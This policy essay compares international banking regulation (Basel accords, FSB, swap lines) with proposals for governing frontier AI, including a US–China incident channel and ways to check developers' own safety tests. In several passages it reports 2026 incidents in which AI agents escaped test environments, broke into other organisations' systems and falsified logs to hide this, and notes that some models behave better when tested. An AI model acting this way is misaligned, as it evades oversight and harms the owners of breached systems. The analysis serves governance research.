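Technical staff can often provide emergency help without waiting for diplomats. When the malicious program WannaCry spread through computers around the world in 2017, experts in different countries worked together outside normal diplomatic channels. Chatham House cites this example and proposes that allied governments form rapid-response teams for AI, most likely within the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members already test models together. Health agencies and computer-security centres have similar teams. The AI teams are still mainly a proposal, and the institutes would need a new mandate and, in some countries, much more money.

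The teams would also depend on companies for nearly all their information. A central bank learns that its own banks are short of dollars when they ask for them, but a developer whose agent has broken into someone else's system may prefer to investigate privately before reporting it.

If a digital attack on banks caused a shortage of dollars, the Federal Reserve could use swap lines with other central banks, as it did after the physical attacks of September 2001. Nothing in the design of those lines would prevent this. They wouldn't repair the banks' systems, but they would keep solvent banks in business while engineers did.

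### The US–China incident channel

Warning another country is much easier than lending it a model, and rivals can do it as well as allies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng proposed a notification system shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. It could include warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world and about actions by autonomous systems that the other side might mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two presidents agreed to the system and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Trump told reporters, when speaking of AI more generally, "We didn't spend that much time talking about it," according to The Irish Times.

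The US and China both have a selfish reason to use the channel. If an American company's AI agent gets into a Chinese power grid, Washington will want Beijing to know that it was an accident before Beijing decides how to respond. Australia, a US ally, has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Such a discovery would be much more dangerous between rivals.

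Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed somewhat about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one when an agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer alerts, but it might not cover intrusions that have not yet caused harm, which is when they may look most like espionage.

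Triolo also pointed out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise the officials on the hotline may learn of an accident from the other government. They would then need technical staff who can work out what happened, and rules to protect the secrets in a report.

Little is publicly known about how the channel works. On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to establish it and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not include who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bessent also said that Trump and Xi agreed at the Shenzhen summit that month that humans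 must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

The central bankers of 2008 had decades of practice, while American and Chinese officials have a much shorter and less successful history on AI. Their first dialogue, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this largely to how the American side had staffed it. Giving the new channel to career technical staff would make it more likely to outlast the presidents who agreed to it.

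A warning must also be believable. A government that had ordered an attack would have a strong reason to call it an accident. To convince Beijing, Washington might have to hand over records of what the agent did, which could reveal how capable the model is. Even records may not be enough, because an agent could falsify them. VOA reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

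Central bankers had less need to trust one another's claims, because each swap came with collateral. The penalty rate also discouraged banks that didn't need dollars from borrowing them.

### Asking another country to stop a system

In the worst case, a warning would come with a request to shut down an AI system. Chatham House wants developers to build shutdown mechanisms into their systems, and governments to prepare emergency powers that take effect under conditions set in advance and that courts can review. The June 2026 cut-off suggests that the United States can already get a model offline quickly. But it did so for its own purposes, and other governments have no established way to request a shutdown.

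Emergency requests to halt an AI model would be hard to judge. Borrowers in 2008 paid for the help they got, so their requests were mostly sincere. A government that asks a rival to halt its best model loses nothing if the alarm is false, and may gain several weeks on the rival. The rival would want proof, but there may not be time to check it. It might help to require the requesting country to pause its own comparable systems until both sides had examined the evidence, since a false alarm would then delay its own work too.

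A request for help can also arrive too late. Banks that received dollars in October 2008 could often repay them within months, and although a delay of a few days in lending was costly, most of them stayed in business. Money can stop a panic because the main problem is fear that nobody will lend. But if an AI agent has copied medical records, or a model's weights are on thousands of private computers, the operator can shut down only the machines it controls, and the other copies remain.

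## Common rules for banks and for AI developers

Emergency lending can end a panic, but it does little to prevent the next one, and a bank that expects a rescue may take more risk. Governments therefore also make banks hold capital, which is funding from shareholders rather than from depositors or other lenders. Shareholders lose first when loans go bad, so a bank with 8 of capital for every 100 of loans can lose 8 before it becomes unable to repay its depositors and other lenders in full.

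Shareholders would often prefer less of this protection. Suppose a bank has 8 of capital and earns 1 a year on every 100 it lends, after paying its depositors and staff. If its regulator requires capital of 8%, the bank can lend 100 and earn its shareholders 12.5% a year. If the regulator requires only 4%, it can lend 200 and earn them 25%. Alternatively, it can charge less and take customers from banks in stricter countries. A government that tightens its rules alone may therefore lose business to one that doesn't, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the two financial centres.

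### A deal between New York and London

In 1982 Mexico and then other Latin American countries couldn't repay their debts, which exposed how little capital the largest American banks had. The next year Congress told regulators to set minimum capital requirements and to press other governments to do the same. American banks complained that their foreign competitors, especially the Japanese, faced no comparable rules.

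On 8 January 1987 American regulators and the Bank of England published a joint proposal. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) attributes the initiative to "growing demands from banks with international activities" for more similar rules. Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the pact a "breakthrough", according to Time.

The two countries wanted others with major banking centres to follow, and they had some leverage because large international banks needed to be in New York and London, where American and British regulators decided who could open or expand. Governments that stayed out risked having their banks held to a standard they had not helped write. Japan reached an agreement with the two countries later that year, and in July 1988 the Basel Committee's dozen member countries agreed on the accord now known as Basel I. Banks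 had until the end of 1992 to comply. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it.

### The 8% rule and how banks got round it

Under Basel I, a bank multiplies each loan by a weight for its risk and needs capital equal to 8% of the result:

capital = 8% × risk weight × loan

| What the bank holds | Risk weight | Capital needed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to a company | 100% | 8 |
| Home mortgage | 50% | 4 |
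| Loan to a bank in a rich country | 20% | 1.6 |
| Bonds of a rich country's government | 0% | 0 |

Banks can exploit such broad categories through regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or reshaping an activity to escape a rule while keeping its substance. Every company loan has the same weight, whether the company is sound or close to failing. If a loan to a sound company earns the bank 1 and a loan to a weak company earns 3, both need 8 of capital, so the riskier loan is three times as profitable for shareholders as long as the borrower repays. A bank can therefore replace its safe loans with risky ones and report the same capital ratio as before.

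Banks also noticed that a promise to lend for up to a year required no capital, so they made promises for 364 days and kept renewing them. The backup funding they promised their off-balance-sheet vehicles before 2007 often took this form. A bank needed capital equal to 8% of the company loans it held itself. If it moved the loans to a vehicle and promised to fund the vehicle in an emergency, it needed little or no capital, although it still bore much of the risk.

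In 2004 the Basel Committee tried to make the risk weights more accurate. Its new accord, Basel II, let large banks estimate risk with their own models, reasonably assuming that a bank knows its borrowers better than the committee does. But this also gave banks a reason to make optimistic estimates. If a bank's model lowers the weight on a mortgage from 50% to 20%, the capital the bank needs falls from 4 to 1.6 for every 100 lent.

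The British mortgage lender Northern Rock got permission in June 2007 to use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed. It expected the requirement to fall, so it announced a higher dividend the next month. In September it ran out of short-term funding, which the capital ratio doesn't measure, and customers queued to withdraw their savings. In 2013 the Basel Committee reported on an exercise in which 32 large banks had assessed the same borrowers. Their assessments differed enough to move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points.

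Basel III, agreed by the committee in stages from 2010, requires more capital and limits what banks can gain from their models. A deliberately crude safeguard requires a bank to have capital of at least 3% of everything it holds, whatever the risk weights. In 2017 the committee added an "output floor", which stops a bank's models from reducing its total weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the floor applied to a single mortgage with a standard weight of 50%, the weight could fall only to 36.25%, and the bank would need capital of 2.9% of the loan instead of 1.6%.

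### Standards without legal force

Basel standards are not legally binding, so they take effect only when the committee's 28 member jurisdictions apply them through their own rules and supervisors. Governments have some reason to do so, because investors may charge a bank more for funding if its home country's rules fall short of the standards, and a host country can refuse a branch to a bank it considers badly supervised.

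Reviewers from other countries grade each country's rules. In 2025 they found Britain's rules on stable funding and large exposures "largely compliant", one notch below the top grade, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). A bad grade is embarrassing but carries no penalty. In 2014 reviewers rated the EU "materially non-compliant", partly because it had exempted many derivative contracts between banks and ordinary companies from a new capital charge, but the EU kept the exemption.

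The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has no more legal power than the Basel Committee, but its members include finance ministries as well as supervisors. It is best known for its yearly list of global systemically important banks, those whose failure could do serious damage worldwide. The committee scores banks on thirteen indicators, as the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) explains. The indicators fall into five equally weighted groups: size, links to other institutions, difficulty of replacement, complexity, and business abroad.

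A bank's score is its share of the total for a large sample of banks, averaged across five measures. A bank with 3% of the total for size, 2% for links, 2% for replaceability, 4% for complexity and 1.5% for business abroad would average 2.5%, or 250 points. That puts it in the second category, which requires extra capital of 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Chatham House points out that crossing a threshold also automatically triggers closer supervision and planning requirements, so no official has to decide to be tough on a particular bank.

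The November 2026 list has 29 banks. Gandel (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* that only JPMorgan Chase faces a capital surcharge of 2.5%, while BNP Paribas's surcharge rises from 1.5% to 2% and the Japanese bank MUFG's falls to 1%. The category above JPMorgan's, at 3.5%, is empty. Regulators try to keep it empty to discourage banks from growing into it, according to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

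### The record up to 2026

Large American banks now hold more than twice the capital they had before the crisis of 2007–2009, an increase of about $1 trillion, according to Mondaq's *Loosening The Reins* (2026). That is a bigger change in behaviour than most climate agreements have produced. But more capital doesn't make a bank safe from a run. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements in March 2023, when it lost its customers' confidence and the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS.

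Member jurisdictions have been slow to adopt the last parts of Basel III, which the Basel Committee completed in 2017 and 2019. By the end of September 2025, the output floor was in force in around 80% of them but the market-risk rules in only about 40%, according to the committee's *RCAP on timeliness*. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* notes that a third had put every revised standard into effect, while seven of the 28 had no draft rule for at least one of them.

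Governments agreed on common bank rules because they worried about putting their own banks at a disadvantage, and the same worry is now delaying some of those rules in Europe. The EU has applied Basel III, except for its market-risk rules, since January 2025. It had already postponed the market-risk rules for two years. In June 2026, the European Commission adopted temporary changes to them for another three years, including a multiplier that offsets the extra capital some banks would need (The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*). The Commission first wants to see what the United States and Britain do, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*.

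American regulators proposed in 2023 to raise large banks' capital requirements by about 20%, more than the Basel standard called for. Banks persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Federal Reserve to reconsider, Asharq Al-Awsat reports, and the plan was never adopted. The replacement, proposed in March 2026, would cut requirements for the largest banks by up to 4.8%, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026). On 1 December 2026, eighteen years after Lehman Brothers failed, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*).

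The American plan would lower capital requirements overall, but parts of it are stricter. The Basel part alone would slightly raise requirements for some banks, and most of the reduction comes from other changes, including smaller surcharges for systemically important banks. The plan would also return the largest banks to a common method for measuring credit risk, ending the use of their own models, which regulators began to allow twenty years ago.

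Chatham House argues that many states affected by the 2008 crisis had little say in the rules that followed, because institutions dominated by rich economies wrote them. The FSB has members from 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 others through regional groups (FSB, 2026). A similar body for AI would probably have even fewer members, because it could do its main job with the few governments that host frontier developers. People harmed elsewhere would again depend on rules that their governments had no part in writing.

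### The FSB turns to AI

Banks are already using AI agents. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft the FSB published on 10 June, offers them twelve recommendations. For example, a bank's directors should oversee how it uses AI, and the bank should test its systems, keep humans in charge of risky uses and monitor its dependence on outside suppliers. The FSB presented the recommendations as options to choose from and stated that it did not intend to set an international standard.

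Bowman, who started the project and chairs the committee behind it, wanted less demanding guidance for lower-risk uses. In July she invited comments on where the draft was too prescriptive and where it neglected material risks (Bowman (2026), *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*). The final version in October was firmer about agents. It advises firms to define in advance when an agent must get human approval, according to UA.News' *FSB strengthens agentic AI oversight recommendations*. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways (PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026)).

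These practices are voluntary, but supervisors are likely to draw on them when they examine banks, according to Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). A bank that must explain how it checked its AI supplier will ask the supplier for evidence, so some of the pressure should reach developers, but only through what they sell to banks. A bank can refuse to buy a model, but it can't stop the developer from training one or attackers from using it.

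Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bankers on 31 August 2026. His most immediate concern was that frontier models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes him as writing that these risks "will not respect national borders". According to Seers, he also warned that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, and said that supporting safe release "on a global basis" should be a priority.

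Bailey was asking for something his own institution can't deliver. The FSB said only that it was looking at steps "within its mandate and expertise", and its members supervise banks, insurers and markets but don't license AI developers. Still, finance ministers are a useful audience because they have more influence over a president or prime minister than most people who write about AI safety do.

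### A stability board for technology

In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then headed the AI developer Inflection AI, propose a separate Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the FSB. Its officials would look for AI risks to world stability, coordinate the response to crises and deal directly with the largest technology companies. Bremmer and Suleyman also recommend a scientific panel like the IPCC and an understanding between the United States and China that borrows from arms control.

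The idea spread a little. The UN's advisory body on AI, which included Bremmer, mentioned a "techno-prudential" model in its interim report of December 2023. Microsoft, which Suleyman joined in 2024, lists managing emerging risks to global stability as one function that AI governance could borrow from the FSB. Governments followed up the UN body's work by creating the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, but not a stability board. Trager's standards body is modelled on the FATF rather than the FSB.

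Bremmer and Suleyman's board would need powers that the FSB lacks. They want it to be able to take down an extremely dangerous model that somebody has uploaded, or to direct national authorities to do so. The FSB can't direct national authorities to do anything, so its record provides little evidence of whether governments would accept such orders.

They also want AI rules to have no gaps, but bank rules have always had them. As requirements on banks rose, less regulated lenders took a growing share of the market. Regulators can tolerate some of this because a well-capitalised bank remains safer even if a risky fund opens, but protection against AI misuse depends on the developer with the weakest safeguards.

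The proposal could more easily borrow the practice of supervisors sharing information about the same few firms, but even this requires supervisors. When the G20 created the Financial Stability Board, nearly every member already had officials with the legal power to inspect a bank and close it. AI safety institutes can test the models that developers give them, but most can't demand access or stop a release. An AI stability board founded now would therefore have few regulators to coordinate.

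### Extra duties for the largest developers

A scoring system for developers could measure their share of frontier computing power, how many banks and hospitals rely on their models, how hard those models would be to replace, and how much of their research they leave to AI agents. Companies above a threshold might have to maintain stronger security and undergo longer outside testing. Just as large banks write plans for their own failure, these companies might also need plans showing how customers would keep working if a model suddenly went offline. Such a plan could have helped Anthropic's users in June 2026.

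This would suit the risk Carney described, that too many users depend on a few models. It would work less well for misuse, because a company with few customers could still release a model that helps people build weapons. Regulators would need a separate test for dangerous capabilities that applied to developers of any size.

Scores based on market share have another weakness. If every bank in the sample doubled in size, no bank's score would change. That is tolerable for banks, but if every AI developer's models became twice as dangerous in a year, the developers' scores and duties would also stay the same. A fixed measure avoids this problem, though companies then press regulators to loosen it. American regulators use fixed coefficients to calculate their own surcharge. The 2026 plan would update these for economic growth and inflation, which would lower the capital of eight large banks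 by 3.8%. AI developers would no doubt press for similar updates to a fixed compute threshold.

### Self-run safety tests and banks' own models

A developer that designs the safety tests for its own model is in much the same position as a bank under Basel II. It knows the product best, and it saves time and money if the result is reassuring. Even without cheating, it can get that result through dozens of defensible choices about which tests to run, how hard to try to make the model misbehave and how to read a borderline result.

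Supervisors can check a bank's risk model against its actual losses. A market-risk model might predict the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days in a year of 250. If the bank exceeds it on five days or more, regulators raise its capital requirement, and at ten they presume the model is wrong. AI developers could do something similar for common failures by predicting how often users will get past a safeguard and then counting how often they do. Nobody can check a predicted one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe this way. Some AI models also behave better when they are being tested, a problem that bank examiners don't face with mortgages.

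Three remedies from banking look worth copying:

- Several developers and safety institutes could assess the same model, as the 32 banks assessed the same borrowers. If their conclusions differ widely, regulators will know how little weight to put on any one of them.
- A floor could limit how much a developer gains from its own results. Above a certain size, every model would need a minimum of security and outside testing, however safe its developer found it.
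- A crude measure could back up the refined one. Training compute is a poor guide to danger, much as total assets are a poor guide to a bank's risk, but it is hard to talk down.

### Examiners inside the company

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keep examiners at the largest American banks all year. Some frontier AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company in a similar way. This is better than testing a finished model from outside, because the evaluators can see how the company reached its conclusions and what it left out.

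Evaluators at AI developers only partly resemble bank examiners. A bank can't choose its examiners, refuse them a document or send them away, and their agency can order the bank to change. Evaluators work at a developer by agreement, so the developer has a say in who comes, what they see and whether they return. Evaluators may have one advantage in that they can publish their findings if their contract allows it, while bank examiners' findings are mostly secret.

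Even examiners with full legal powers can become too friendly with the firms they supervise, a problem known as regulatory capture. In 2009 David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed the New York Fed's supervision at the Fed's request and found that its staff were too deferential to banks. One person he interviewed had noticed the capture within three weeks of starting the job. Evaluators who depend on an AI developer for access, and perhaps for their next job, face at least as much temptation to be lenient. Having a public body choose and pay evaluators and rotate them between companies would help. The White House accord does not specify who chooses its signatories' auditors.

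### What would a developer hold instead of capital?

A bank's capital absorbs losses and makes shareholders more careful, because the losses are theirs. The most literal counterpart for AI developers would be money set aside, or insurance, to compensate people harmed by a model. This might work well for ordinary accidents. A developer whose agent damages another company's systems could pay for the damage, and an insurer would want to inspect the developer's safeguards before insuring it.

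Capital rules work badly for the largest harms, some of which, such as deaths in an engineered pandemic, money cannot undo. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and runs a 1% risk each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected cost to the world is $5 billion a year, but the owners can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected cost is $1 billion. Making the company set aside $20 billion of its existing shareholders' money would barely change this, since they already stood to lose the whole company. Capital rules affect banks so strongly because banks borrow most of what they lend, while the leading AI developers have raised much of their money from shareholders.

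Another candidate is a minimum share of computing power for safety work. Regulators could measure it, and it would make racing a little more expensive for all developers at once. But a company could relabel ordinary product testing as safety research, which is the same kind of arbitrage as the 364-day promise. Companies don't always keep to such a share even when they choose it themselves. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but dissolved the team within a year.

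A third option would tie required protections to what a model can do. A developer whose model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack would need stronger security before it trained a more capable one. This option comes closest to the purpose of a risk weight, but it depends most on tests whose results the developer can influence.

### Would governments supervise firms they want to win?

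American and British regulators made their deal in 1987 after their banks had asked for more similar rules. Congress had already ordered American banks to hold more capital, and they wanted foreign competitors to bear the same cost. American AI developers have less reason to ask for common rules while federal law requires so little of them. Binding domestic rules might therefore have to come before an international agreement, to give developers a reason to want one. But developers might instead lobby against the domestic rules, as banks did in 2023.

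Lobbying continues after a government has chosen its regulators. The campaign group Better Markets has sued the Federal Reserve and Bowman, alleging that she secretly met the heads of Wall Street banks to shape the new capital rules. *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's reply that the suit is premature while the rules are pending. The allegation remains unproven. Bowman has told Congress that her plan was a compromise, and that the banks' preferred method would have lowered capital to levels that made some people uncomfortable.

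Governments sometimes restrain a national champion. In 2025 the Swiss government proposed rules that could make UBS hold about $26 billion more capital, despite the bank's loud objections. UBS's balance sheet is far larger than the Swiss economy, and ministers had learned from Credit Suisse that the government has to step in when a big bank fails. That experience gives finance ministries a reason to be strict even with banks they are proud of, but the delays to Basel III show that worries about competition often outweigh it.

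Governments have more to gain from AI than from banking, but what they would owe after an accident is less clear. A country with a leading developer can expect tax revenue, military advantage and influence over everyone who depends on its models. The American government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, which shows that it will act against American companies when it sees a threat to national security. Bank supervisors have a further reason to act, because governments have promised to repay depositors. No government has yet made a comparable promise to an AI developer's customers or to the victims of an AI accident, many of whom could live abroad.

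## Does agreement have to wait for a disaster?

Governments have mostly tightened bank rules after crises. Basel I followed the Latin American defaults of 1982, and Basel III followed the crisis of 2007–2009. AI governance may develop the same way, with governments agreeing on little until a catastrophe frightens them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) starts from that expectation and advises governments to draft now what they will want to adopt after a crisis. Chatham House published the paper in March, four months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

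### Three premises and three crises

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Rivalry makes serious agreement on AI close to impossible at present.
2. A large enough shock removes the obstacles, but only for a short time.
3. What governments adopt in that time depends on what somebody prepared beforehand.

Wilkinson and colleagues agree with Leicht that the United States gains little from a treaty. China won't let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training methods. Smaller countries want access to AI more than they want rules for it. Governments also spend far less on AI than the major developers do. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for two years, which the paper estimates is less than those developers spend in a week.

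The second premise draws on the political science concept of a "focusing event", a rare and highly visible shock that concentrates harm and holds public attention. After such a shock, leaders have to decide quickly, people who would normally block a decision give way, and doing nothing starts to look worse than cooperating. Then public attention fades and the old opposition returns. The third premise is that nobody can design an institution in that time, so leaders use whatever they already have.

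| Crisis | What helped or hindered, according to Wilkinson and colleagues | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–2008 | It hit every major economy, experts understood how it spread, and central banks could act | The Financial Stability Board and Basel III |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Experts could handle a narrow technical problem informally, but no international body had authority over it | Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks, with little new internationally |
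| COVID-19 | Governments disputed the origin of the virus and blamed one another, and the World Health Organization (WHO) couldn't enforce anything | Separate national responses, then a pandemic agreement that is vague or non-binding on critical points |

WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost about $8 billion worldwide, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. COVID-19 was the largest of the three shocks, killing more than 7 million people by the official count and perhaps 19 to 36 million by estimates of excess deaths, but it produced the least cooperation relative to its size.

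Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the differences to four factors. People must see the event as a shared threat rather than someone's isolated failure. Someone must have the authority to decide quickly, and others must accept that authority. Legal and institutional routes for acting must already exist. Enough powerful players must still want the reform after the panic ends. On this account, the most productive crisis would do undeniable harm to all the major powers, in a field where people trust the experts.

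### How well the history fits

The third premise has the best support. G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, less than seven months after Lehman Brothers failed, by enlarging the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had founded in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis. Governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents, one on warning other countries and one on emergency assistance, within five months of the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. They negotiated at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had already published non-binding guidelines on both subjects. They did not adopt a convention on the safety of reactors themselves until 1994.

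But the world had prepared for a pandemic too. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments agreed on binding health regulations, under which the WHO declared an emergency in January 2020. Wilkinson and colleagues say the WHO was too weak to lead because it couldn't enforce its advice. But the Financial Stability Board can't enforce anything either, so incentives seem to better explain why the responses to the two crises differed. A rich country in 2008 stood to lose if its neighbours' banks failed, whereas a government in 2020 could protect its own people by buying vaccines before others did.

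The second premise is weaker, because many shocks have not removed the obstacles to agreement. In June 2017, a month after WannaCry, a UN expert group on how states should behave in cyberspace broke up without agreeing on a report. That same month, the malicious program NotPetya exploited the same flaw as WannaCry and did even more damage. Climate disasters have recurred for decades. A heatwave killed tens of thousands of Europeans in 2003, and the 2022 floods in Pakistan helped poorer countries win a fund for climate damage, but neither led to a comparable leap in emissions cuts. In the example of ten countries that share an atmosphere, a flood might persuade a country that each cut is worth 2 to it instead of 1, but that is still less than the 4.5 the cut would cost.

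Agreement doesn't always need a disaster, either. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, when most of the skin cancers that scientists expected from ozone loss lay decades ahead. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole two years earlier had alarmed people, but it was a measurement, and scientists hadn't yet established the cause. Another example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down chemicals called HFCs and is Wilkinson and colleagues' own model of a ready-made treaty. A draft led by the United States had existed for years before enough governments came round to it, which they did without a sudden catastrophe.

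A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, points to two bodies that governments founded quickly, the International Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force. The first followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, but the second was founded in 1989 without a sudden emergency.

| | Substantial agreement | Little or none |
|---|---|---|
| After a disaster | Nuclear accident conventions, Basel III | COVID-19, most climate disasters |
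| Without one | Montreal Protocol, Kigali Amendment, Financial Action Task Force | AI before July 2026 |

Since there are examples in all four boxes, a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement. It may still make agreement much more likely, but a handful of famous cases can't show by how much. People who study crises tend to pick the ones that led to reform, because those left institutions behind to study. Wilkinson and colleagues usefully include a failure, COVID-19, but their sample has no agreement made in calm conditions and none of the many little-remembered crises that led to no reform.

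### The containment failures of 2026

In 2026, four of the leading developers reported that their models had gone beyond a test and entered other organisations' systems: OpenAI on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

OpenAI first reacted by pausing some training and moving resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, on models OpenAI was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

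A month later another agent got onto the internet from a supposedly sealed environment. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements made since July had been insufficient. OpenAI again paused training on its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. It also cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had been less honest in tests than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions.

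Both pauses were OpenAI's own. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a joint pause with rival companies, but Siddiqui (2026) thought they might struggle to agree (*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In August, PYMNTS ran a story about OpenAI's slowdown under the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Companies have made some progress on common rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi (*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

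National authorities mostly used existing laws. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the attorneys general of 15 American states asked the company to preserve its records, citing possible breaches of consumer and privacy law. Alabama and California later issued subpoenas. Dempsey lists these steps in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* and cautions that much of the wider activity "may be churn". ITWeb reported in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* that more than 20 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large models, while President Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and offered a voluntary framework.

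*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the European Union maintained that its existing AI rules were enough, though legal experts questioned their scope. British regulators warned in March that AI agents might secretly collude. Five months later, Britain still had no prospect of a framework, according to GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance*.

International developments in the autumn included a brief from the UN's scientific panel, a Security Council meeting, the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, the US–China incident channel and the Paris Call. None of these sets binding limits on developers. Alex Krasodomski, who co-wrote the March paper, sees an opening in Britain's G20 presidency, provided the United States and China take part (*How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026)).

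### Too small a shock, or the wrong theory?

These events fit the four factors fairly well. People disagreed about how to frame the Hugging Face breach. Johannes Klingebiel, a German media researcher, told Straight Arrow (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that talk of a model "going rogue" shifts blame from the company to its product. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, called the breach a foreseeable failure that followed from OpenAI's own choices. The UN panel saw both poor security and agents that had adopted goals of their own. The remedy depends on who is right. Companies and national regulators can make test environments more secure, but a flaw in how everyone trains agents is a stronger reason for international rules.

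Authority was just as scattered. Many Security Council members worried about intruding on other UN agencies, and the IPS Journal article concluded that sharing authority among everyone leaves no one in charge. The harm was also uneven. AI agents from American companies had got into other people's systems, including an Australian government portal, so governments elsewhere could treat the problem as an American one.

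Defenders of the crisis theory can say that the shock was too small, since the reported incidents caused no mass deaths or financial collapse. Sceptics can answer that rivalry continued through repeated alarming disclosures and would continue through a disaster too. The evidence from 2026 fits both views. This points to a weakness in the theory, because whenever a crisis brings no reform, its defenders can say that the harm was too small, too uneven or too poorly framed. The year's events do support the third premise, because the attorneys general and the UN panel, who already had their powers or mandate, acted within weeks.

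### A disaster could close the window or speed up the race

Banks can rebuild their capital after a crash, but an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down might leave no comparable chance to learn. A plan that relies on the first large disaster to prompt reform assumes that the world can recover from it and that working governments will remain to carry out the reform.

A recoverable disaster could also make rivals race faster. In the two-state race, an accident that raised both governments' estimate of the chance of disaster from 10% to 30% would put them above the 20% threshold, where their dilemma becomes an assurance game. But agents that break into well-defended systems also look like a weapon, so the accident could make winning alone more attractive. If it raised the prize for winning alone from 10 to 14, the threshold would rise to (14 − 6)/20, or 40%, and both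 states would still race.

In 1945 the atomic bomb made international control of atomic energy a serious proposal, but it also made the Soviet Union hurry to build its own bomb. In 2026 the rivalry between the United States and China likewise continued despite alarm about AI. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face reported an intrusion, Xi Jinping promoted a new Chinese-led AI organisation that observers saw as a rival to American efforts, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). In September, Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, urged people to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to use it as a pretext for entrenching American developers or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

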